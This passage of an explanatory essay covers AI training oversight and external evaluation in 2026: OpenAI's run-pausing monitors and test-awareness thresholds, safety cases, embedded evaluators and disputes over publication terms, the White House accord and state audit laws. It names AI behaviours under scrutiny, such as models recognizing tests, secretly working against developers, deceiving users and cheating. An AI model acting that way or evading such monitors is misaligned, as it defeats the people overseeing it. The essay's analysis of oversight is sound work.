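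According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the first guidelines said developers should set thresholds that block a run if models too often recognize that they are being tested, keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, and have a monitor that alerts a person on call and pauses the run automatically. People can set such thresholds before the data arrive. These guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. By November 18, OpenAI was also describing a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and from there to the public.

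This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed. Most of the people who judge the case still work for OpenAI. Decisions "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions. That committee is further from the production chain than a research manager, but it gets most of its information from the company.

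A safety case can also go wrong when its writers already believe the system is safe. Contractors completed a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft in 2005, a year before a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan. The safety case should have identified the danger of the leaking fuel. The official review blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because the type had flown successfully for some 30 years. The usual protection against this is an independent reader whose job is to attack the argument.

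### Outside evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with employee-level access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Embedding evaluators directly addresses structural secrecy. An outsider who could read internal records and question staff might have connected the May and June warnings at OpenAI.

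An early trial suggests that outside review can work. Between July 21 and August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring agents. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed.

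Control over publication became the main dispute. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knows control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's September principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay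 is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that a model deceives its users.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter from evaluators that objects to commercial ties of this kind. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

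OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; to publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence |
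| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no publication of results on models that only OpenAI uses |

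Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. In return, Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and the board's committee will receive the full findings. Transluce takes no payment and states that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

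Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not leave OpenAI the final say on so much of what outsiders examine. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support the criticism. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Because OpenAI presented the assessments as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention the pledge, he suspects a retreat, though he hopes he is wrong. If people judge the next round against the accord, the weaker promise will have become the baseline. OpenAI and Transluce plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a chance to check whether this has happened.

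An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that OpenAI's feedback had led them to change their report's structure, emphasis and tone, but that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has a similar limitation, because the companies approved what non-public information METR could disclose. However, METR intends to repeat that report periodically instead of waiting for a release, so it could catch drift between releases.

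Clean reports will need the same careful reading as clean flight records. If a model tried to deceive its developers in one session out of 100,000, a random sample of 20,000 sessions would have about an 82% chance of containing no attempt. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says more broadly that it is very hard to learn much from test results about what happens outside the test settings. A company that treated four clean assessments as proof of safety would be repeating the mistake that evaluators are supposed to prevent.

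### The accord and the state laws

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and one page long, and Reuters notes that it did not specify how the reviews should work, so the companies have been settling the terms in private contracts. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets OpenAI's reference to the accord as a sign that political pressure forced the company to act. Such pressure is useful while it lasts, but in Rasmussen's account, safety campaigns lost their effect when people stopped pushing.

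Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't depend on the developer for access or funding and who are free to publish what they find. Their model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA and the airlines and publishes its findings in full. Transluce meets the funding condition, but OpenAI still decides what it sees, and Accenture meets neither the funding nor the access condition.

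State law could make AI auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. California's planned registry of auditors would make it easier to find out who is auditing and whether they are qualified. But auditors would still be dependent if developers could choose them from the list and pay them, as shipowners did with the classification societies that certified their ships. Illinois's audits, due from 2028, could go further by being compulsory. Their value will depend on whether auditors can see internal models as well as released ones, and on what happens to a training run when an auditor is not convinced.
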